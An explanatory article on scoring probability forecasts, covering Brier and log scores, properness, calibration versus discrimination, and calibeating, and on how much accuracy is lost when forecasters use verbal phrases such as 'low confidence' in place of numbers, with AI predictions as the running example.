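# Calibration scoring and stated confidence in predictions about AI

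## How a probability forecast is scored

A probability forecast states, as a number, how likely an event is, and other people can score that number once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed many of the scoring methods, beginning with forecasts of rain, and statisticians, psychologists and economists took them further. Some people who predict the course of artificial intelligence (AI) state probabilities. Others use a phrase such as "low confidence" or give no measure of confidence, and without a number, nobody can score their confidence directly.

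A question about AI needs a deadline and criteria written in advance so that the answers can be graded. Resolving the question means officially determining its outcome under those criteria. A hypothetical example is whether any company will, by 31 December 2027, sell to the public a robot that can empty a dishwasher and put everything away in a kitchen it has never been in. The question resolves yes if an independent tester reports that such a robot, on sale by the deadline, did this in at least eight of ten unfamiliar homes, and no otherwise.

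Suppose an engineer who works on household robots thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true. That probability, written as 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, is her credence, q. Other people can't see q, only the probability she states, p. She may state a higher number to sound decisive, or one closer to 50% for fear of looking foolish. Much of the theory of scoring concerns the gap between q and p.

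### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the engineer states 0.7 and the robot arrives in time, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it does not, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average of the individual scores. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, and somebody who is certain and wrong every time gets 1.

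Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because existing ways of grading forecasts were distorting the forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect his grade than to predict the weather, and so ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a grade that could not push forecasters in an undesirable direction. His original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figures above.

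The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2, the unit is the bit. If the engineer gives a probability of 0.7 to the robot arriving, she scores −0.51 bits if it arrives and −1.74 bits if it does not, since she gave only 0.3 to the second outcome. A perfect score is zero, and each halving of the probability lowers the score by one bit. Many authors drop the minus sign and treat the result as a loss. The rule goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who lectured on the subject to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951 and published the lecture the next year. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of that paper, offers a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions its connection with information theory.

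### Why the honest number scores best

Neither formula contains any term for honesty. Honesty pays because of what the forecaster herself expects to happen. The engineer believes that the event has probability q, so she expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Her expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), reflects her own uncertainty about the robot. At q = 0.7 it is 0.21, whatever she says. The first term penalizes misstatement, since it is zero if she states her credence and positive if she states anything else. Overstating and understating by the same amount add the same penalty, so announcing either 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 adds 0.04 in expectation.

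For the log score she expects q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope of this expression in p is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so the expected score peaks exactly at p = q. The cost of any other answer is the difference between the peak and what she gets:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the engineer, the divergence is 0.22 bits when stating 0.9 and 0.12 bits when stating 0.5. The two errors are no longer equal, because 0.9 is nearer the edge of the scale, where the logarithm falls steeply.

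A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that no stated probability has a better expected score than one's true credence. It is strictly proper if every other stated probability has a worse expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005, the report version of an article published in 2007), Gneiting and Raftery credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the general idea back to Good. They also set out which formulas are proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation for outcomes of any kind. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the account that most later writers build on in 1971.

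Savage's result can be shown on a graph, with the scores reversed if necessary so that higher is better. The horizontal axis is the engineer's credence, and the vertical axis is the score she can expect if she states it honestly. For a strictly proper rule, the resulting curve sags in the middle like a hanging chain. If she states p when her true credence is q, her expected score is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so misstating her credence lowers her expected score by the vertical gap between the curve and the line at q. This gap is (p − q)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score.

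Any curve that sags in this way yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. Gneiting and Raftery report a condition from Savage that singles out Brier's rule on yes-or-no questions. If the penalty for misstating 0.7 as 0.9 must equal the penalty for misstating 0.9 as 0.7, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities, then the penalty must be a multiple of the squared difference between the two.

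### Two plausible rules that fail

Without the squaring or the logarithm, a score can reward a forecaster for overstating her confidence. The linear score, for example, gives her points equal to the probability she assigned to what happened, so 0.7 on the robot earns 0.7 points if it arrives and 0.3 if it does not. Her expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a straight line in p. Whenever her credence q is above one half, the line rises until p = 1, so she expects to score most by claiming certainty. An even simpler rule gives one point if the forecaster's probability was on the correct side of 50%. The table shows the engineer's expected score under each of the four rules, given her credence of 0.7.

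| Stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score, bits (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) | One point per correct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.220 | −0.91 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | −0.88 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.220 | −0.92 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | −1.10 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
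| 1 | 0.300 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear score, the honest answer earns 0.58 and a claim of certainty earns 0.70, so a forecaster who understands the scheme will round every opinion to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

Counting correct calls has a different flaw. The engineer gets the same score whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%, so exaggerating neither helps nor hurts her score. This makes the rule proper but not strictly proper. Any outside reward for sounding sure, such as attention or a consulting fee, then gives her a reason to exaggerate, and her score would not reveal the exaggeration however many questions were resolved. People who judge a pundit by how many predictions "came true" are using this rule, usually without having chosen it.

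### Calibration and discrimination

A proper scoring rule encourages a forecaster to report what she believes, but her beliefs may still be poor, and a single average score does not show in what way. Suppose a second forecaster, a journalist, has answered ten similar questions about AI. He gave a probability of 0.9 to five of the events and 0.2 to the other five. Three of the events he rated at 0.9 happened, as did one of those he rated at 0.2.

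| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

His Brier score is 2.45 divided by ten, or 0.245. Four of the ten events happened, so the base rate is 0.4.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The journalist is calibrated at 0.2 and overconfident at 0.9. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The journalist's forecasts show some discrimination, since events in his upper group happened about three times as often as events in his lower group. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into these two components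 and a third that does not depend on the forecaster. He called the first two "reliability" and "resolution", and the second term can confuse readers who know "resolution" as the settling of a question.

The split follows from the algebra already given. Within a group of questions that all received the same p, let f be the fraction that happened. The average loss in the group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), the earlier identity with an observed frequency in place of a credence. Averaging the first part over the groups gives the calibration error. Averaging the second part gives the uncertainty of the whole set, base rate × (1 − base rate), less the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate, which is the discrimination. For the journalist:

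- calibration error: ½ × (0.9 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.045
- discrimination: ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.040
- base-rate uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240

And 0.045 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.245, as before.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* proposes a way to get the same figures without the formula. The method compares the scores of three sets of forecasts: the journalist's original forecasts (0.245), the same forecasts with each 0.9 replaced by the observed 0.6 (0.200), and the base rate for every question (0.240). The first score minus the second is the calibration error, and the third minus the second is the discrimination. Because the method uses only differences between scores, it also works with other scoring rules. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits into calibration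 and discrimination in a similar way, not just scores based on squared error.

Someone who knew nothing about the individual questions and gave all ten a probability of 0.4 would have scored 0.240, better than the journalist. That person's calibration error is zero, because 40% of the events given 40% did happen. The discrimination is also zero, because the forecasts are all the same and nobody could use them to decide which development to prepare for. Gneiting and Raftery make the same observation about climatological forecasts, which repeat the historical frequency for the date and place. These are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration of probability on a few outcomes. The journalist did have information, but his overconfidence raised his score slightly more than that information lowered it.

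Brier's paper gives a real example with the opposite result. Ten forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times, scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, much better than the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored. Nobody could have known that 30% rate in advance, and Brier noted that a climatological guess of 20% would have scored 0.44. Rain forecasters can at least estimate the base rate from earlier years' records, but for questions such as the one about the dishwasher, it is often unclear which past cases to count.

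Brier also compared stated and observed frequencies for a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time; when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts were therefore informative but miscalibrated. Brier advised such a forecaster to adjust the probability scale, and added that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

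A calibration figure from a handful of forecasts is weak evidence about the forecaster, so ten questions are not enough to show that the journalist is overconfident. Even if his 0.9 forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the five outcomes were independent, there would be about an 8% chance that three or fewer of the events happened. AI questions are often far from independent, because one technical advance can settle several of them, and this makes a bad run more likely.

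The third component, uncertainty, can also make comparisons between people misleading. A forecaster who takes only questions with a base rate of 5% has an uncertainty term of 0.0475, against 0.25 for one who takes questions with a base rate of 50%. The first will have a far better Brier score without any skill. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a "skill score", which measures relative improvement over a reference forecast, but skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

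### Calibration without expertise

Calibration is the easier of the two virtues to acquire. Zhu and Ebert, two meteorologists, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Savage described an extreme case, an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. Sono (2006) quotes the passage in English in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last section of Savage's paper. Savage called this expert a "perfect fool" and judged him as useful as an omniscient one, because a client need only reverse what he says. In Murphy's terms, the fool has the worst possible calibration and the best possible discrimination. Reversing his forecasts moves his Brier score from close to 1 to close to 0.

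Dean Foster, a statistician, and Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, have proved a theorem about this asymmetry. They use two components instead of three, the calibration score and a "refinement" score that equals base-rate uncertainty minus discrimination. The journalist's scores are 0.045 for calibration and 0.200 for refinement. Their work builds on a 1998 paper in which Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that some procedures produce calibrated forecasts in the long run no matter what happens, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. These procedures need no knowledge of the subject, so a long record of good calibration does not by itself show that a forecaster knows anything about AI.

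In 2023 Foster and Hart introduced "calibeating", which means beating a given forecaster by achieving a Brier score no worse than that forecaster's refinement score. In one simple method, a second forecaster keeps a tally of outcomes for each probability the first one uses. Whenever the first repeats a probability, the second forecasts the average outcome in that tally so far. If the journalist has said 0.9 twenty times and twelve of those events happened, the second forecaster answers his next 0.9 with 0.6. If the journalist's pattern continues, his Brier score will stay at about 0.245 while the second forecaster's approaches 0.200. The second forecaster gains the journalist's skill at sorting the questions without his overconfidence. The method works as the forecasts come in, which is harder than correcting a record once the frequencies are known.

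Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, asked whether these guarantees depend on squaring the errors. They considered only bounded rules, which limit the possible loss. A procedure that is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule, because the calibration score under any such rule is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the Brier calibration score. Calibeating, however, does not always carry over from one rule to another. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule. The choice of rule can therefore affect which of two calibrated forecasters counts as better informed. They also give procedures for which calibeating does carry over, including one that requires the imitator to keep a tally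 for each combination of his own forecast and the other person's.

The guarantees apply to long sequences of forecasts. A forecaster with only three resolved questions about AI has very little to score, and an imitator would do better to argue with the forecaster.

### Confident errors

Brier and log scores both reward honest forecasts. They seldom differ by much for forecasts in the middle of the scale, but they do near 0 and 1. The difference is visible if the robot does not arrive and we compare the scores of people who were increasingly sure that it would.

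| Stated probability of yes | Brier score if the answer is no | Log score if the answer is no, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −3.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | −6.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −9.97 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

When a forecast turns out to be wrong, raising its stated confidence from 99% to 100% adds about 0.02 to the loss under the Brier score but an infinite amount under the log score. The forecaster's average log loss then stays infinite, however good the later forecasts are. The reasoning behind the infinite penalty is that a person who gives an event zero probability rules it out whatever the evidence, and the event then happened.

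The Brier score and the log score can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nineteen of twenty AI questions resolve yes, and one forecaster said 99.9% each time while another said 85%. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score (0.050 against 0.058, where lower is better), because nineteen near-perfect answers outweigh one bad miss. She does worse on the log score, averaging −0.50 bits against −0.36, where higher is better. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rules value the same forecasts differently. For this reason, *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package scoringrules, advises choosing a rule that reflects one's beliefs about what makes a forecast good.

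Scoring rules can be compared by how much weight they give to different users of a forecast. Some users will act on a 1% chance of the event, others only if it is more likely than not. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score for yes-or-no questions is in effect a weighted total of the losses such users would suffer, each with a different threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who would act at 1% counts about twenty-five times as much as one who would act at 50%. Counting correct calls gives all the weight to the user at 50%.

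The Brier score therefore gives forecasters very little reason to think hard about whether an unlikely event has a probability of 1% or 0.1%, even if rare outcomes are the ones that matter most. Suppose an analyst thinks that some AI accident has a probability of 1% but states 0.1%. This adds 0.000081 to her expected Brier penalty, the same amount as stating 50.9% when she believes 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds nearly ninety times as much to her expected penalty as the second.

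The infinite penalty causes practical problems. Some teachers of decision analysis require students to put a probability on every answer in a multiple-choice exam and mark the results by a strictly proper rule. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) explains that the best strategy is then to state one's true beliefs and not to guess. The blog Decision Science News raises the question of whether a student who gives 0 to a right answer under the log rule gets minus infinity for the whole exam. Experimenters who pay their subjects by the log score have the same problem, because they cannot collect an infinite amount from a subject. In 1971, Robert Winkler dealt with this by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when imposing the penalty.

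The floor caps the loss at about ten bits, but the score is then no longer fully proper. If the floor applies only to the penalty, a forecaster whose credence is below roughly 0.27% does better to state zero, because she gains a little if the event doesn't happen and the floor limits her loss if it does. Brier's score needs no floor. Brier thought experience would deter forecasters from putting down "only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them, since they would soon find that they were fooling nobody but themselves. He attributed some of the early criticism of the score to the first users' disillusionment at finding how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

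### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that a forecaster does best by reporting her true beliefs assumes that she cares only about her expected score. The last section of Savage's 1971 paper discusses how real experts differ from such a forecaster, and most of these differences apply to people who make forecasts about AI.

Larger payments give an expert more reason to think before she answers, but they can also push her stated probability away from her credence. If losing $10,000 would affect her more than gaining it, she will adjust her answer to avoid the loss. Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would do better, and he doubted that any serious cash incentive could work for events with odds of one in a million. He also warned that reputation complicates every application of proper scoring rules to professionals, because an expert wants to appear worthy of her position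 as well as be worthy of it. Even a sensible client may start to discount his expert's figures if he learns that she is an optimist. If she suspects this, she may inflate them in advance, and Sono quotes the warning that the two of them "may well be on the escalator to perdition" at that point.

A harder obstacle arises when the forecast influences the event. In Savage's example, an oil company asks a geologist about a possible well. If she says there is no oil, the company will not drill, and nobody will learn whether she was right. The same problem arises when a patient does not have an operation or a college does not admit a student. If a warning about an AI system leads its developer to withdraw the system, the harm does not occur, and an observer cannot tell whether the warning prevented the harm or was wrong from the start. Savage's partial solution was to give the expert a small share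 of the whole business, so that she gains from good decisions even when no one can test her individual statements.

Savage was most hopeful about what scoring could do for forecasters privately. He wrote that "vagueness is a major obstacle" to people working out their own probabilities, and that a first reaction often changes a good deal once a person reflects on what it implies. Those who had experimented on themselves and others generally felt that frequent practice with proper scoring rules helped them overcome this vagueness and reach their own figures faster and more accurately. Savage admitted that this claim would be hard to test and was hard even to state precisely.

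## What phrases such as "low confidence" cost in accuracy

Vagueness also causes trouble between people, when a forecaster has a probability in mind and passes on only a phrase. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, open with a well-known case. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%. Their written report told the president only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable odds. The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. (*Vague verbiage in forecasting*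 repeats a version in which the intended figure was 25%.)

A forecast of 30% would have earned the chiefs a Brier score of 0.09. A reader who took the phrase to mean 60% would have scored 0.36.

### Official vocabularies and their readers

Intelligence agencies met this problem in 1951, when Sherman Kent's office at the CIA warned of "a serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. People took those words to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Kent wrote in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the office had a duty to find language that "would convey to the reader our exact judgment". He proposed a fixed list of phrases, each with an agreed numerical meaning.

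The current American list of probability terms is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as *ICD 203*. It offers two sets of seven terms. "Unlikely" in one set and "improbable" in the other both mean 20–45%. The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the sets.

Most readers have never seen the list of official meanings for these phrases. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned numbers to 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of answers for each phrase. The table compares some of those answers with the official meanings. The last column excludes the lowest 10% and highest 10% of answers.

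| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% (US) | 2% | 1–10% |
| Improbable | 20–45% (US) | 10% | 1–30% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% (US) | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% (UK) | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 55–80% (US) | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% (US) | 95% | 90–99% |

People agree fairly well on phrases at the ends of the probability scale but poorly on much of the rest. "Improbable" and "unlikely" are official synonyms, yet the median reader considers one half as probable as the other. "Realistic possibility", a standard term in British intelligence reports, produced more disagreement than any other phrase in the quiz. The quiz-takers were mostly native English speakers in Britain and America, and Thimons notes that they were highly educated, so inexperience with the language explains little of the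 disagreement.

Publishing a list of definitions does not help much. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writers had in mind. With the words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised this only to 39%, and fewer than half of those given the link clicked on it. When the sentences included the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for probability ranges, especially when they address the public. On Wintle's evidence, such a standard would need to put the number next to the word every time, and the number would then convey most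 of the meaning.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Phrases such as "low confidence" can be misread, but they also lose information even when the reader knows their official definitions. If a forecaster reports both a 2% and a 30% probability as "low confidence", the reader can't tell them apart. Replacing an exact probability with a broader category is called coarsening, and Friedman and colleagues set out to measure how much it reduces accuracy.

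The researchers used the records of the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The sample included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. Every forecast was a number, so they could score it, round it to the middle of a category and score it again.

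The researchers tried several sets of categories. They divided the probability scale into three equal bins for low, moderate and high confidence, with midpoints of 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%. They used two bins, with midpoints of 25% and 75%, for expressions such as "we judge" or "we assess", which suggest only that a claim is more likely true than false. They also tested the seven terms of the 2015 directive and the seven equal bins of an older official scale. Because forecasts on the same question are far from independent, they averaged the scores on each question and then calculated the percentage by which rounding made that average worse. The table gives the mean loss over the questions, with the median in brackets.

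| | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Loss with two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Loss with three confidence levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Loss with seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
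| Loss with seven official terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters, the people who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year, lose the most accuracy under every scheme because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with.

The mean losses are averages of percentages, and questions on which the superforecasters were nearly perfect dominate them. The 562% figure can't be the rise in the average score, because raising 0.093 by 562% would give about 0.62, and a forecaster who says only 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.5625. If a superforecaster said 2% and the event did not happen, the score was 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 16.7% raises the score to 0.028, which is almost 7,000% worse but a difference of less than 0.03 points. The medians describe the typical question better. By that measure, three confidence levels made the superforecasters'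 scores about 55% worse, and the seven official terms made them less than 2% worse.

Rounding forecasts to seven equal bins made the superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale, not just near certainty, with average losses ranging from 1.8% in the middle bin to 85.8% in the outermost ones. The other forecasters were less reliable at the extremes. For the sample as a whole, rounding the forecasts in the outermost bins improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%, because the log score penalizes misplaced near-certainty so heavily. Nineteen percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and the researchers changed these to 0.01 and 0.99 when calculating the log score to avoid infinite penalties.

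For each question, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins into which forecasts could be grouped without a statistically detectable median loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1, and 42% of the questions needed more than seven. When they repeated the analysis for each person, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins. Their regression implies between three and four for an ordinary participant of average skill. This doesn't show that the three confidence levels preserve all of that participant's accuracy, because the test can miss a real loss, and it had less data for people who had answered fewer questions.

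An hour of randomly assigned training in probability added about two thirds of a usable bin, and working in a team also helped. Numeracy, education and several measures of thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. Kent had divided colleagues into "mathematicians" and "poets", and these results give the poets little reason to avoid numbers.

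### Why three categories cost more than seven

When a calibrated forecaster reports a credence of q as m, her expected Brier score worsens by (q − m)². If her credences are spread evenly across a bin of width w and she always reports the midpoint, the average loss is w²/12. Because the loss grows with the square of the width, using three equal bins loses (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as much accuracy as using seven.

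| Equal categories | Width | Added to the Brier score | As a share of 0.167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

The last column compares the loss with 0.167, the average score of a calibrated forecaster whose credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Friedman and colleagues found mean losses of 31.4%, 11.8% and 1.9% for their whole sample, which are in the same order as those in the table but about twice as large. One reason is that real forecasts bunch near 0 and 1. A forecast of 1% is almost 16 points from the midpoint of "low", while the average forecast in an evenly filled bin is about 8 points from the midpoint.

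The same bunching explains why the seven official terms did better than seven equal bins. The official list has narrow bands for the top and bottom 5%, where tournament forecasters put many of their answers. If credences were evenly distributed, the official terms would worsen the score by about 0.0033, nearly twice as much as equal bins, because "unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 percentage points. A vocabulary for rare AI accidents would need finer divisions near zero than the official list has.

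The effect of rounding also depends on the forecaster's calibration. Suppose that events she gives a 2% chance happen 10% of the time. Rounding her 2% up to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, moves it closer to the true frequency and improves her score. Rounding therefore hurts an overconfident forecaster by discarding distinctions she drew correctly, but helps her by making her most extreme forecasts less extreme. This is probably why the untrained forecasters, who had the worst scores, lost the least accuracy from rounding.

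### A 2% credence reported as "low"

Suppose an analyst gives some AI accident a 2% chance of happening within the year but reports the chance as "low". A reader who knows the three-bin scheme takes this as 16.7%. The table shows how the two numbers score if 2% is right.

| | Brier score, 2% | Brier score, 16.7% | Log score, 2% | Log score, 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.0004 | 0.0278 | −0.03 bits | −0.26 bits |
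| Accident | 0.9604 | 0.6944 | −5.64 bits | −2.58 bits |
| Expected | 0.0196 | 0.0411 | −0.14 bits | −0.31 bits |

Under both scoring rules, using the word instead of a number more than doubles the expected loss. The vaguer forecast scores better in the one case in fifty where the accident happens, so an observer who looked only at that case would conclude that the analyst was wise to avoid a number.

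The reader can also lose money. Suppose he can prevent the accident by spending a tenth of what it would cost him. The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 10%, so he buys it at his estimate of 16.7%. If the analyst's 2% is right, he pays five times what the protection is worth, even though he reasoned correctly and the analyst told him nothing false.

### Three meanings of "low confidence"

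The analyst in that example meant a low probability. People also use "low confidence" in two other senses, and a listener often cannot tell which one the speaker means. Suppose the engineer from the dishwasher example says she has "low confidence" that the robot will arrive by the end of 2027. She may think it improbable and give it a 2% chance. She may be unable to choose between yes and no, which puts her near 50%. Or she may think the robot is 70% likely to arrive by then but know that she has little evidence for that figure.

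If her listener takes her to mean 16.7%, the expected Brier score rises by 0.02 when she meant 2%, 0.11 when she meant 50%, and 0.28 when she meant 70%. The last figure is about thirty times the average increase from rounding to three bins, so confusion about what "confidence" means can add far more error than a coarse scale does.

In American intelligence doctrine, "confidence" refers to the strength of the evidence for a judgment. Analysts set confidence levels mainly by the quality of their sources, according to the National Intelligence University, though some also weigh the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the possibility of deception. Sentences that contain both a likelihood and a confidence level have confused senior officials, and writers also mix up the two. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential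 election, which includes a guide to probability terms but uses none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI expressed "high confidence" in the claim that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability of the claim or the strength of the evidence.

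Resilience is how little a person expects her credence to move with more evidence or thought. Two coins can have the same probability of heads but differ in resilience. Suppose one coin is fair and the other lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. If both land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 68% for the biased one. The original 50% was therefore more resilient for the fair coin, but as a forecast of the first toss it had the same expected score for both.

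The engineer can state both her probability and how much further evidence might change it. She might say, "I put it at 70%. If I spent a day with the manufacturer's test results, I would expect to end up at either 50% or 90%, with equal chances." The two possible figures must average 70%, because if she expected to finish lower on average, she would already have a reason to give a lower figure today. For the same reason, thin evidence doesn't require her to move her estimate to 50%.

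A listener can use her second statement to calculate how much further research should improve her forecast. At 70% her expected Brier score is 0.21. After the day's work it would be 0.25 if she ended at 50% and 0.09 if she ended at 90%, an average of 0.17. The expected improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20 points by which she expects to move. Other people can also check such claims by recording her probabilities before and after further work on many questions and seeing whether they moved about as much as she said they would. Neither the calculation nor the check is possible if she says only "low confidence".

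### The objection from false precision

Many analysts avoid numbers because they think numbers suggest more precision than their judgments have. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal scale by saying that numerical ratings would "imply more rigor than we intend".

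Part of this objection is that the finer distinctions are noise. The tournament data are evidence that a three-level scale discards useful information, and that for good forecasters a seven-level scale does too. But rounding to the nearest ten points worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected score by only about 0.0008, and rounding to the nearest whole percentage has almost no effect, so "12.4%" is very rarely worth saying instead of "12%". The forecasters seem to have known this, since about three quarters of their answers were multiples of five. More digits can matter near the ends of the scale, because a forecaster who rounds 0.4% to zero gets an infinite log penalty if the event happens.

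The rest of the objection is that listeners may read too much into a number. A person who hears "12.4%" may reasonably infer that a model or a body of data lies behind it, and may trust it over the vaguer opinion of somebody better informed. The natural remedy is to state the estimate's resilience, so that the listener knows how much work went into it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals that tested whether numbers make people reckless. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, the results supported the critics, because using numbers magnified overconfidence, particularly among the weaker performers.

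Overconfidence is the strongest reason to doubt that the tournament results apply to working officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Using only three confidence levels would have helped such people, because moving their 90% to 83.3% reduces the calibration error at that level from 0.109 to 0.069.

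Coarsening forecasts is a poor way to correct overconfidence, however. Moving the same forecasts to 57% would remove the error, and only someone with a record of numerical forecasts can know that 57% is the right correction. Using words doesn't prevent overconfidence either. A random subset of the officials' answers used official phrases instead of percentages and showed much the same bias. Two minutes of training reduced the bias significantly. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, and the officials would presumably take more care over a real decision.

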